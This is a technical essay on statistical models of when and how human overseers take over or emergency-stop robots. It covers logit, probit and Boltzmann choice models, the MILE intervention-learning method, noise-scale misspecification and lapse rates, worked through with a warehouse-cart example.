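McFadden's 1972 working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, published in 1974, derived the formula from random errors in people's valuations. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, researchers were already using the formula, but its derivation from an economic theory of choice was new.

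The psychologist Duncan Luce had reached the same form in 1959 without assuming an error distribution. Under Luce's rule, each option has a fixed positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Setting the weight to exp(v/s) gives the Boltzmann model. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's characterization requires data on choices from every possible set of options, while a later one, by Luce and Suppes, covers choices between all pairs.

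A log of emergency stops contains neither kind of data. Each row records a choice between stopping and one of the system's actions, never between two of the system's actions, so any frequencies between 0 and 1 are compatible with Luce's rule. A logistic curve that fits the timing of someone's emergency stops is therefore no evidence that a Boltzmann model would predict which correction they'd choose with a joystick.

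### The maximum-entropy argument

The Gumbel distribution makes the algebra easy, but it's hard to see why an overseer's errors should follow it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann model differently. They assume only that the reward from a person's choices is, on average, within some fixed amount of the best available. Many distributions satisfy this condition. To avoid assuming any further pattern, Jeon et al. choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

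To find this distribution, we maximise the entropy while holding the average value fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 + vᵢ/s − k = 0,

where 1/s and k are the multipliers for the two conditions. It follows that pᵢ is proportional to exp(vᵢ/s). The larger the average loss a person tolerates, the larger s is.

The warehouse overseer loses an average of about 0.23 units of value per manoeuvre compared with someone who always decides correctly. If the limit on loss applies to the average over the five manoeuvres, the distribution with the greatest entropy is the logistic model with c = 3 and s = 1. If the overseer instead kept the loss to 0.23 on every manoeuvre, s would be about 1.2 for A and 0.8 for C. A single noise scale therefore assumes that the overseer tolerates more loss on some manoeuvres than on others, in exactly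 the proportions that make s the same for all of them.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a related argument by Ortega and Braun that if working out the best option takes effort, the Boltzmann model is the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between the options and can make only a limited effort. An overseer probably doesn't start out indifferent, since leaving the machine alone is the default. If the overseer starts with a 10 per cent inclination to intervene, the same calculation divides the odds of intervening by nine, which is equivalent to adding 2.2s to c. A fitted threshold of 3 could therefore be mostly habit, and one couldn't tell this from the log.

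These arguments give a learner a reason to use the Boltzmann form when little else is known, but they are weak evidence that people behave that way. The result also depends on what the learner treats as known. Among all error distributions with a given standard deviation, the normal distribution has the greatest entropy, so the maximum-entropy principle can equally well lead to the probit model.

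### Many similar corrections

In the Boltzmann model, the ratio between the chances of two options is exp((vᵢ − vⱼ)/s), whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Gérard Debreu with first objecting, in 1960, that it is unrealistic when a new option closely resembles an existing one. (Cundy and Filan describe the Boltzmann model as violating the property. In fact the model satisfies it, and Debreu's complaint was that people often don't.)

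In the standard example, a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus, and then an identical blue bus starts running. The model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the car's share falls from one half to one third. In reality, the blue bus would mostly take passengers from the red one.

This can be a serious problem for a joystick, but not for an emergency stop, where there are only two options and so only one ratio. Manoeuvre A has no shortfall, and with one possible correction the chance of a takeover is 4.7 per cent. If the learner instead lists 20 equally good steering angles as corrections, the Boltzmann model predicts a takeover with probability 20·exp(−3)/(1 + 20·exp(−3)), which is 50 per cent. The manoeuvre is the same, so the increase comes entirely from how finely the learner divided up the steering.

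The learner also has to guess which corrections the overseer considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about reward. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who chooses between walking across a city and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle.

One remedy is to treat a takeover as two decisions: whether to intervene, and which correction to make. *Nested logit*, Bierlaire's lecture slides on transport modelling, groups the two buses together and gives the group a combined value. For the overseer, the group is the set of corrections, and its combined value is s₂ ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/s₂), where s₂ is the noise in choosing among them. Twenty equally good corrections add s₂ ln 20, or about 3s₂, to the value of intervening. If s₂ is 0.1, the chance of a takeover during manoeuvre A rises from 4.7 to only 6.3 per cent. If s₂ is 1,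 the same as the noise in deciding whether to intervene, the model becomes the plain Boltzmann model and the chance is 50 per cent.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, instead use normal errors that can be correlated, so that an overseer who overrates one steering angle will tend to overrate its neighbours too. The choice probabilities then have no simple formula and are harder to compute. In 1976 McFadden considered the exact calculation prohibitive for more than five options, and researchers later turned to simulation.

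In 1984 Hausman and McFadden proposed a way to test whether any of this is necessary. The model is fitted to all the options and then again to a subset of them. If independence holds, the estimates shouldn't change systematically. With a joystick log, one could drop every row where the overseer steered left and refit the model to the rest.

### Scores from the warehouse log

A learner can also invert the formulas to estimate (g − c)/s from p, the share of occasions on which the overseer intervened. Under the logistic model, the estimate is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the probit model, it is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies.

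| Manoeuvre | Interventions in 100 | Log-odds | Probit score | Log-odds ÷ probit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2.9 | −1.64 | 1.79 |
| B | 12 | −2.0 | −1.17 | 1.70 |
| C | 27 | −1.0 | −0.61 | 1.62 |
| D | 73 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| E | 88 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 1.70 |

The log-odds are close to the true values of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2 because a logistic model produced the data. Both noisy models recover how far each manoeuvre is from the threshold, whereas the hinge loss gave A, B and C the same score.

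If the learner knows the shortfalls, it can fit a straight line to these scores. McFadden's survey attributes this method to Berkson, who used it for the logistic model in 1944. The fit should give less weight to frequencies near 0 or 1, because a few more or fewer interventions change their scores a lot. With 100 decisions per manoeuvre, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.46 for A and 0.23 for C. A weighted line through the log-odds gives c = 3.0 and s = 1.0, and one through the probit scores gives c = 3.0 and s = 1.7.

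Berkson's method needs many decisions in the same situation, but a robot rarely encounters exactly the same state twice. Learners therefore usually maximise the likelihood, which is the product over all rows of the probability the model assigns to the overseer's decision.

The two models fit this log about equally well. The fitted probit model predicts 4.2, 12.5, 28.4, 72.3 and 87.9 interventions, all within 1.5 of the actual counts. In general, if s is 1.7 times as large in the probit model as in the logistic model, their predicted chances of intervention never differ by more than about one percentage point.

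One percentage point is a lot when the chance itself is tiny. Consider an action with a shortfall of 10, twice as bad as anything in the log:

| Error distribution | c | s | Chance of no intervention at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.98 | 1.72 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Logistic | 3 | 1 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Cauchy | 3 | 0.95 | 4 in 100 |

A chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level rejects none of the three on the warehouse counts, not even the Cauchy. The log therefore contains very little information about how often this overseer would fail to stop a catastrophe, and the prediction of that rate comes almost entirely from the assumed tail.

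The threshold depends much less on the error distribution. McFadden's survey describes Charles Manski's maximum score method, which picks the parameters that predict the most choices correctly and doesn't assume a particular distribution. For a yes-or-no log, this means minimising contradictions with the sharp rule. Counting contradictions is therefore a reasonable way to look for c even when the overseer is noisy, as long as the errors are as likely to be positive as negative. But it only narrows the warehouse threshold to between 2 and 4, and it doesn't estimate s.

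### The unit of value

The five warehouse frequencies determine only the five ratios (g − c)/s. If the shortfalls aren't given, a learner has seven unknowns (the five shortfalls, c and s) and has to fix two of them by convention. Setting A's shortfall to 0 and s to 1 makes c about 2.9 and the other shortfalls about 1.0, 1.9, 3.9 and 4.9, in units of the overseer's noise. Thurstone did the same when he took one sample's quality as zero and its fluctuation as the unit of measurement.

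Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that a scale still exists even if the data can't identify it, and that the scale matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. Suppose the night-shift overseer has the same preferences and threshold as the day-shift overseer but is twice as noisy, so s is 2. The scores shrink to −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. A learner that keeps s at 1 will estimate that E is only 2.5 units worse than A, when the true difference is 5. Outside information can prevent this mistake. If the warehouse knows the shortfalls of two manoeuvres, perhaps from the delays they cause, it can determine both c and s.

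MILE uses a probit model for whether the overseer intervenes and a Boltzmann model for which correction follows. Korkmaz and Bıyık set the noise scale in both models to 1. Since only one scale can be fixed by a choice of units, fixing both is an assumption about how noisy one decision is relative to the other.

Using the same s for every manoeuvre is also an assumption. Thurstone could let each sample have its own amount of fluctuation, because comparing five samples in all pairs gives ten frequencies for nine unknowns. An intervention log for five manoeuvres gives only five frequencies, so the learner has to assume that the overseer judges a slow scrape along a rack as accurately as a fast swerve.

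### When the noise disappears

As s approaches zero, (g − c)/s goes to plus or minus infinity and the noisy models become the sharp rule, except that an action exactly at the threshold still has a one-half chance of triggering intervention. The EPFL lecture slides *Multinomial logit* also give the opposite limit, in which infinite noise makes every option equally likely.

Jeon and colleagues show that without noise, each choice constrains the reward so that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other. A reward that is the same for everything satisfies all such constraints, and Spencer and colleagues' hinge terms have the same flaw. The noisy models avoid it. If every manoeuvre scores exactly at the threshold, each row has probability one half, and the natural logarithm of the likelihood is −347 for the 500 warehouse rows. With the log-odds in the table above, it is −210, so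 the informative scores fit the data clearly better.

But the noisy models have trouble with data that are too clean. Suppose the overseer had intervened 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 times. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable, because a threshold between 2 and 4 divides the interventions from the non-interventions without a single exception. With the threshold at 3, the logistic model gives:

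| Noise scale s | Logarithm of the likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | −93 |
| 0.5 | −29 |
| 0.25 | −3.7 |
| 0.1 | −0.009 |

The likelihood keeps rising as s shrinks, so no value of s is best. If the learner has fixed s at 1, the scores grow without bound instead, and D appears to be infinitely bad. In practice, the fitting program reports a large number that depends mostly on its stopping rule.

A prior, meaning an initial assumption about which scores are plausible, keeps the scores finite, but the estimates then depend on the prior. After 100 interventions in 100 cases, the most probable score for D is 4.5 under a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and 7.2 if the standard deviation is 10.

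Separable data put an upper limit on the noise. If s were 0.25, a log this clean would occur only about once in 40 attempts. But small logs can be separable by chance. If the cart performs each manoeuvre once, the original warehouse overseer, with s = 1, will ignore A, B and C and stop D and E about 40 per cent of the time. With two runs of each manoeuvre, this still happens 16 per cent of the time.

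More runs of D and E would barely help to estimate s. Manoeuvres with shortfalls between 2 and 4 are the useful ones, because the overseer may intervene in some runs and not in others. Thurstone's scaling has the same limitation, since it works only within what he called the "confusing range", where people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements.

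## Training a policy or reward with a noisy model

The warehouse overseer's curve gives the probability of a takeover, but a cart needs a policy, or a reward from which to compute one. MILE (model-based intervention learning) trains a policy directly from a probit model of the overseer. Other methods use a Boltzmann model to infer the reward. All of these methods need a noise scale, which researchers usually pick by hand.

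### The overseer in MILE

Because a robot can't check every movement with a person, Korkmaz and Bıyık have the overseer compare two guesses before seeing the robot's next action. One is the action they would take themselves, which follows a Boltzmann model with a noise scale of 1, so action a has a probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The other is their mental model of the robot, meaning what they expect it to do. If V is the average value of the actions they expect, the chance of an intervention is

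Σₐ π(a|s) Φ(Q(s, a) − V − c).

Suppose a cart is heading for a rack of glassware. Braking has a value of 5, carrying on has a value of 2, and the overseer thinks the cart will carry on with probability 0.9. V is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The overseer would brake with probability 0.953, in which case the chance of an intervention, with c = 1, is Φ(5 − 2.3 − 1), or 96 per cent. The overseer would also carry on with probability 0.047, in which case the chance is only 10 per cent. The model therefore predicts an intervention 91 per cent of the time overall. If the rack holds cardboard boxes and carrying on has a value of 4, the prediction drops to 37 per cent, although the overseer expects the same behaviour from the cart.

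The model also has to predict which correction the overseer makes. Korkmaz and Bıyık multiply the probability of intervening by π(a|s), which treats the decision to intervene and the choice of action as independent. Their own formula makes them dependent, because an overseer who would brake is much more likely to step in than one who would carry on. At the cardboard rack, the formula implies that the overseer drives on into the boxes in 10 per cent of interventions, while multiplying the two probabilities gives 27 per cent.

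### Replacing values with probabilities

The robot doesn't know the action values. Under the Boltzmann model, however, it can get differences in value from the overseer's policy:

ln π(a|s) − ln π(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. At the glassware rack, ln 0.953 − ln 0.047 is 3, the same as 5 − 2. This substitution removes Q from the model, so MILE needs neither a reward nor an estimate of value. The substitution also works for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, where π is a probability density.

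One neural network represents π and another represents the mental model. The learner looks for a π that would explain the overseer's behaviour, and the robot then uses that π as its policy. The mental model is needed only during training.

The substitution is exact for a Boltzmann overseer, but real overseers may differ. An overseer might always steer carts down the left side of an aisle out of habit, even though the right side would do just as well. A network that copies these corrections gives the right side a very low probability, which MILE treats as a large loss of value. Or an overseer might steer around glassware and cardboard with equal precision, which produces the same gap in log-probability for both, even though hitting the glassware is much worse. Training also uses the timing of interventions, which can partly correct these errors.

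### The two losses

For continuous actions, Korkmaz and Bıyık minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5.

The intervention loss J₁ is the average of −ln p over all steps, where p is the probability the model assigned to what the overseer did, intervening or not. The policy loss J₂ is the average of −ln π(a|s) over the overseer's corrections. When there is a fixed list of actions, a single loss can replace both by treating "no intervention" as one more action.

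J₁ lets the policy learn from the long stretches in which the overseer does nothing. At those steps, the loss falls if the policy gives more probability to the actions the overseer expected from the robot. At steps with an intervention, the loss falls if the policy gives the expected actions less probability, and J₂ determines which actions become more likely instead. If the overseer only made emergency stops, the policy would have to learn from J₁ alone. The experiments all included corrections, so they don't test this case.

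Neither loss uses the action the robot actually took, because both assume the overseer hadn't seen it. A sudden swerve therefore doesn't count as approved just because the overseer had no time to stop it. But neither loss ties the mental model to the robot's real behaviour, so the learner can explain a takeover either by giving the robot's expected action a lower score or by supposing that the overseer thought a bad action was more likely. At the glassware rack, the gap of 2.7 between braking and V could come from a 90 per cent chance of losing 3 or a 45 per cent chance of losing 6. In the real-robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık limited this problem by showing people three runs of the initial policy and training the mental model on the same runs before anyone intervened.

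### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated tasks were landing a lunar lander and using a robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. In each task, a weak policy controlled the robot and a better one acted as the overseer. Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR, Sirius and a plain neural network that predicts the overseer's interventions. IWR and Sirius copy both the overseer's corrections and the robot actions that the overseer let pass, with different weights. Every method started from the same weak policy and trained on the same number of interventions.

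After one round of 15 episodes (five for the lander), MILE did best on the drawer and button tasks. It tied with RLIF on the peg task and with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the lander. A longer test on the drawer and peg tasks ran for 20 rounds of one episode each. MILE matched the simulated overseer's success rate within 10 rounds and then exceeded it, while most of the other methods fell short. Expert demonstrations helped the imitation methods catch up on the drawer task, but those methods levelled off at about the overseer's success rate.

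The simulated overseers used MILE's own model to decide when to intervene. MILE therefore had a correct description of the overseer, which the other methods lacked. It wouldn't have this advantage with a real person.

The real-robot test is better evidence. A WidowX arm had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, with very little clearance, using a camera image and its gripper's position. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, couldn't do the task. A person watched the arm and took over with a game controller whenever they wanted. After four rounds of three runs each, Korkmaz and Bıyık measured an 80 per cent success rate for MILE, while the imitation methods had made little progress. They left out RLIF because it had generally done worse than the imitation methods in simulation.

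This was a single task, and a policy can improve even if the model of the overseer is poor, because J₂ trains it on the corrections directly. (A separate study with ten people tested the model's predictions of when they would intervene.)

### What the hand-set values imply

The equations for MILE set both noise scales to 1, but only the lunar lander experiment used that value for the probit. For the other tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık chose a much larger noise scale, which they call σ, along with a threshold for each task:

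| Task | Threshold c | Noise scale s (σ) | Expected interventions at zero shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% of steps |
| Button press | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Drawer opening | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Peg insertion | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| WidowX block task | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The last column is Φ(−c/s), the chance of an intervention when the overseer's own action is no better than what they expect from the robot. On the drawer task, the model gives a 91 per cent chance that an overseer interrupts a flawless robot at least once in ten steps, if the errors are independent. The curve is symmetrical, so the model also gives a 21 per cent chance that the overseer does nothing on a step where the shortfall is twice the threshold.

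Korkmaz and Bıyık report tuning c to keep the simulated intervention rate below 30 per cent, but their values for peg insertion, c = 75 and s = 175, give a predicted rate of at least 33 per cent unless the robot's expected action scores better than the overseer's own. Perhaps the simulated overseers used different values from those used in training.

The large noise scales make training smoother. Log-probabilities vary widely between tasks, so a gap of 140 can be ordinary in one task and very large in another. Suppose the overseer intervenes at a gap of 140 when c is 150. With s = 1, the model gives this intervention a probability of less than 1 in 10²³, and the step adds 53 to the total that J₁ averages, so a few such steps could dominate training. With s = 200, the probability is 48 per cent and the step adds only 0.7.

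These gaps depend on how narrow the policy is. If π is a normal distribution centred on the overseer's action, the gap for an action d standard deviations away is d²/2. The drawer threshold of 60 then corresponds to about 11 standard deviations from the centre, and the button threshold of 150 to about 17. If the standard deviation halves during training, the same threshold corresponds to half the physical distance. So c and s are not fixed traits of an overseer, and we can't conclude from s = 200 and s = 75 that the overseer was more erratic on the button task than on the drawer task.

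It should be possible to estimate s instead of tuning it by hand. The intervention formula is differentiable in c, s and the network weights, so gradient descent could adjust them all together. J₂ already fixes the unit, because the spread of the corrections determines how wide π should be. The timing of the interventions could then determine c and s, if the mental model is roughly right. Hand-tuning is a reasonable way to get a working policy, but it doesn't measure how often the overseer makes mistakes. The 80 per cent success rate doesn't show that s = 100 was the right value for the person watching the WidowX arm.

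### Switching off as a choice

A policy may stop working when the warehouse moves its racks, but a cart that has learned the reward can compute a new policy for the new layout.

Jeon and colleagues show how to infer a reward from an emergency stop by treating it as a choice between switching the robot off and doing nothing. The learner translates each option into a path. Doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was about to follow. Switching off corresponds to the same path up to the stop, followed by standing still for the rest of the available time. If R_off and R_on are the total rewards of these two paths, the Boltzmann model gives

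P(off) = exp(R_off/s) / (exp(R_off/s) + exp(R_on/s)).

This is the logistic model with R_off − R_on as the shortfall and a threshold of zero.

The shortfall here is relative to a parked robot, not to what the overseer would have done. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and the cart will scrape two racks on the way. If the penalty per scrape is 3, finishing is worth 4 and parking is worth 0, so with s = 1 the model predicts that the overseer will stop the cart only 1.8 per cent of the time. If the penalty is 8, it predicts 99.8 per cent. A single stop multiplies the odds in favour of the higher penalty by 55. But the overseer may have stopped the cart to straighten it and then let it continue, which would be sensible even if the penalty were only 3. The learner can't represent this explanation because the model's only options are finishing and parking.

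A threshold of zero also leaves out the effort of reaching the button. It implies that an overseer who sees no difference between stopping and continuing will stop the robot half the time. Subtracting c from R_off would fix this.

When a log contains several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods and let each kind have its own noise scale. The model can then represent an overseer who is unreliable with the joystick but dependable with the stop button.

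### Assuming the wrong noise scale

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a learner assumes the wrong noise scale, s. The paper uses the inverse, β = 1/s, and calls it rationality, so overestimating a person's rationality means assuming too small an s.

One model includes emergency stops as one of three kinds of feedback, along with demonstrations and comparisons between two paths. The overseer sees the robot's whole planned path and chooses when to stop it. The probability of choosing step t is proportional to exp(R_t/s), where R_t is the reward collected up to that step. For a path with rewards of 1, 1, −5 and 1, the best choice is to stop after two steps. With s = 1, the overseer has a 65 per cent chance of stopping there, a 33 per cent chance of stopping earlier, and about a 1 per cent chance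 of letting the robot finish.

The simulated robot moved across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and each learner had to infer the reward for each colour. One learner used the default, s = 1. The other estimated s from a calibration phase, in which the simulated person gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards. Both learners then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot behaved much better with the estimated s than with the default, and about as well as with the true value. When the person was less noisy than s = 1 implies, using the default made the robot's behaviour only slightly worse.

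Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry mathematically. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is among the most likely explanations whatever noise level s the learner assumes. But if the person chooses an option whose reward is L below the best, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−L/s). When L is 2, this limit is 14 per cent for an s of 1 and only 0.03 per cent for an s of 0.25. A learner that assumes too little noise will therefore favour some other reward under which the mistake seems sensible.

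The same thing can happen in the warehouse. The overseer takes over during manoeuvre B in two of five runs about 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a learner sees this, knows that c is 3, and has to decide whether the shortfall is 1, which is correct, or 4:

| Assumed s | What the five runs suggest |
|---|---|
| 4 (too large) | 1.3 to 1 in favour of the correct shortfall |
| 1 (correct) | about even |
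| 0.25 (too small) | 50 to 1 in favour of the wrong shortfall |

This kind of harm occurs only when something fixes the size of the rewards. Otherwise, the learner can offset a small s by scaling the rewards and the threshold. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their candidate rewards the same overall size, and in practice a prior or a known cost often has a similar effect.

In the same experiments, assuming too much noise hardly affected the robot's behaviour, but it made the inferred reward values less accurate. This could matter for predicting whether a shortfall exceeds a threshold, though it may not for choosing between two routes.

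*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports erring on the side of more noise. The paper tests a method for learning rewards from demonstrations and reports that, with little data, the method did best when it assumed more noise than the demonstrator had.

There is less evidence for emergency stops. In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from them accurately, with an average error of 0.048. They also simulated people with systematic biases. When these people were short-sighted, estimating β helped with demonstrations and comparisons but made no significant difference for emergency stops. When they were too optimistic, it didn't help even with demonstrations. The study's seven real participants gave only demonstrations and comparisons.

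*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model of emergency stops. Its simulated overseer adds up the shortfalls so far, giving less weight to older ones, and stops the robot with probability 1 − exp(−λG), where G is this total and λ is the overseer's strictness. The model has no threshold. The chance of a stop is zero if the robot has made no mistakes, whereas MILE's settings for the robot arm imply an intervention on at least a fifth of steps where the robot has made no mistakes.

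In one experiment, the stops came from a lenient overseer, but the learner assumed an overseer 20 times as strict. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is approximately optimal, performance fell from 84 to 29 in one grid task and from 90 to 20 in another. The learner probably treated the lenient overseer's inaction as evidence that the robot was doing well. When Baur and colleagues added demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, the scores with the same mistaken assumption were 100 and 90. They didn't estimate λ, although they note that their method could.

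### Noise scales for particular people and situations

One noise scale may not suit every overseer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives a method for estimating a separate β for each person by maximum likelihood. The learner estimates the product of β and the reward, then divides by its estimate of β. If its estimate of β is 25 per cent too high, the inferred differences in reward are 20 per cent too small, and a better estimate of the product won't correct that error.

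In the warehouse, a learner could compare the day-shift and night-shift overseers on the same manoeuvres. But the log alone isn't enough to distinguish an overseer who is twice as noisy from one who cares half as much about the mistakes.

Noise may also vary with the situation, for example with how many carts an overseer is watching or how long they have been working. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) studies choices between pairs of options, and handles this by estimating the reward together with a scale that depends on the context. The scale is a known baseline plus a weighted sum of features. Without the known baseline, the learner couldn't separate the scale from the differences in reward, because a change in one could cancel a change in the other.

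*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each judgement. The judgements are choices between answers to a question, which are used to train language models. Another language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias affected the choice, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as this probability rises. In the main test, where three-quarters of the simulated choices favoured the biased answer, the trained model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.7 per cent when β was fixed.

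Changing the fixed value of β wouldn't have solved this problem. In a Boltzmann model with two options, people choose the better one at least half the time, however noisy they are. If they choose the biased answer three-quarters of the time, the learner has to infer that the biased answer is better. Similarly, if an overseer habitually stops nearly every cart that reverses, the learner will still infer that reversing is bad, even with a larger s.

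The method's success depended on how well the second language model recognised each bias. The improvement was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent. Horter and colleagues didn't apply the method to takeovers, where it could be risky. If the judge wrongly considers an emergency stop unreasonable, the learner will give little weight to evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

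### A fitting procedure

The first step is to fix the unit and zero point of value. A known cost, such as that of a minute's delay, is a better unit than s = 1 because it leaves s free to be estimated. For the zero point, the learner needs at least one action known to be as good as the overseer's own. Otherwise, it could add the same amount to c and every shortfall without changing any prediction.

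The next step is to estimate c and s using actions with known shortfalls. A warehouse could adapt the calibration phase used by Ghosal and colleagues by telling staff what each scrape and each minute of delay costs, then recording when they stop the cart. If decisions are independent and spread over the manoeuvres as in the warehouse log, the standard errors would be about 0.13 for c and 0.08 for s with 500 decisions, and about 0.4 and 0.25 with 50. Staff may behave differently when the costs are invented, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of calibration can be difficult.

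The calibration should include some actions near the threshold and some beyond it. If the cart is almost flawless, we can estimate little more from the log than the intervention rate at zero shortfall, which depends only on c/s. A rate of 23 per cent is compatible with both c = 150 and s = 200, and c = 3 and s = 4.

The learner can then infer the reward or train the policy, either keeping c and s at their estimates or allowing small adjustments. If calibration isn't possible, it's worth trying several values of s and leaning towards the larger ones when there is little data. Several quantities can still compensate for each other:

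| Change | What can hide it in the log | What would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards double | c and s also double | A known cost |
| Every shortfall rises by 1 | c also rises by 1 | An action known to have no shortfall |
| The overseer is noisier | The overseer cares less about mistakes, with a lower threshold to match | Calibration with known costs |
| The overseer thinks a bad action is more likely | The bad action is less costly | The overseer's predictions of what the robot will do |

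The last row applies to models like MILE, where the overseer acts on what they expect the robot to do. Showing overseers a few runs of the robot helps at the start, but the policy changes after each round of training, so their expectations may become outdated. Occasionally asking them to predict the robot's next move would give the learner some direct evidence of what they expect.

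## Allowing for missed and spurious takeovers

The probit and logistic models describe hesitation near the threshold. They leave out what psychologists call lapses, which are mistakes that have nothing to do with an action's value, such as failing to notice a crash while on the phone or catching the stop button with a sleeve.

The false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m can be added to a noisy model with curve F. The overseer intervenes regardless on a share f of steps, does nothing regardless on a share m, and follows the curve on the rest, so the chance of an intervention is

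P = f + (1 − f − m)F((g − c)/s).

Suppose the warehouse overseer is on the phone 10 per cent of the time and presses the button by accident on 1 per cent of manoeuvres. The chance of a takeover falls from 88 to 79 per cent for manoeuvre E and rises from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent for A. The chance of a mistake changes most for a disastrous action. With a shortfall of 10, the logistic model alone gives a 0.09 per cent chance that the overseer does nothing, and the combined model gives 10 per cent.

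The formula comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use it for curves that relate, for example, an image's contrast to how often a person detects it. The two lapse rates are of secondary scientific interest to them because they want to learn about eyesight, and lapses distort the measurements. In a warehouse, m may be the most important number in the model, since it is roughly the chance that nobody stops a catastrophe.

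Lapses also change how to read the threshold off the curve. At g = c, F is one half and the chance of an intervention is (1 + f − m)/2. If m is 0.2 and f is zero, this chance is 40 per cent, so a learner that takes the threshold to be the shortfall at which takeovers occur half the time will set it too high.

### The cost of one missed takeover

Suppose an action lies four standard deviations of the overseer's error past the threshold, and the overseer does nothing. This single row adds the following to the logarithm of the likelihood:

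| Model | Four standard deviations past the threshold | Eight |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | −∞ | −∞ |
| Probit | −10.4 | −35.0 |
| Logistic | −7.3 | −14.5 |
| Any of these with a 2 per cent miss rate | −3.9 | −3.9 |

A decision exactly at the threshold has a penalty of 0.7. Under the probit model, one missed takeover four standard deviations from the threshold has the same penalty as 15 such decisions. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance from the threshold under the probit model, and in proportion to the distance under the logistic model. If the model includes a miss rate m, the penalty levels off near −ln m.

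A fitting program can reduce a large penalty by moving the threshold towards the missed takeover. As an example, take a clean log in which the cart performs each of the five warehouse manoeuvres ten times and the overseer ignores every A, B and C and stops every D and E. Then add one missed takeover. If the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting thresholds are:

| Model | Clean log | One miss at g = 7 | One miss at g = 13 |
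|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Logistic | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Probit with a 2 per cent miss rate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the probit model, the estimate of the overseer's tolerance perversely rises with the danger of the action the overseer missed. After the miss, the sharp rule has no best threshold, as with the original warehouse log.

If the noise scale is free to vary, the program can flatten the curve instead. Wichmann and Hill give an example from a visual detection task with six blocks of 50 trials. After 299 trials, with no mistakes in the block with the strongest stimulus, the fitted slope is 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrongly, and the slope drops to 0.560. When the lapse rate is also free to vary, its fitted value is 1.4 per cent and the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

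The threshold parameter also appears to rise, from 1.573 to 2.604, but 2.604 is probably a misprint for 1.604. With the other fitted values, 1.604 gives the reported slope of 0.560, whereas 2.604 would give about 0.34. If so, the blink in this example mostly distorted the noise scale and hardly moved the threshold.

We also chose the example to show a large effect. Wichmann and Hill found in simulations that the bias depends heavily on which stimulus levels the data cover. A long log with plenty of ordinary hesitation is much less sensitive. If we add 100 runs of a manoeuvre with a shortfall of 10 to the original warehouse log, and the overseer misses one of them, the logistic estimates change only from c = 3.00 and s = 1.00 to about c = 3.02 and s = 1.04.

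Spurious takeovers cause the same problem at the other end of the curve. The problem doesn't arise in Wichmann and Hill's examples, because their observers choose between two alternatives and guess correctly half the time. Wichmann and Hill point out that it does arise in yes-or-no tasks, and deciding whether to intervene is one.

### Estimating the lapse rates

Fixing m and f at plausible values would be simplest, but Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, warn that a wrong value for one of the fixed parameters can bias the estimated threshold by an unknown amount. Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary, but only between 0 and 6 per cent. Without a limit, the fit can produce a misleadingly large lapse rate when the data include no very strong stimuli. They add that an observer who really lapses more than 6 per cent of the time needs encouragement or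 possibly replacement. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a person responsible for five carts could easily miss more than 6 per cent of what one of them does, so the limit should depend on the job.

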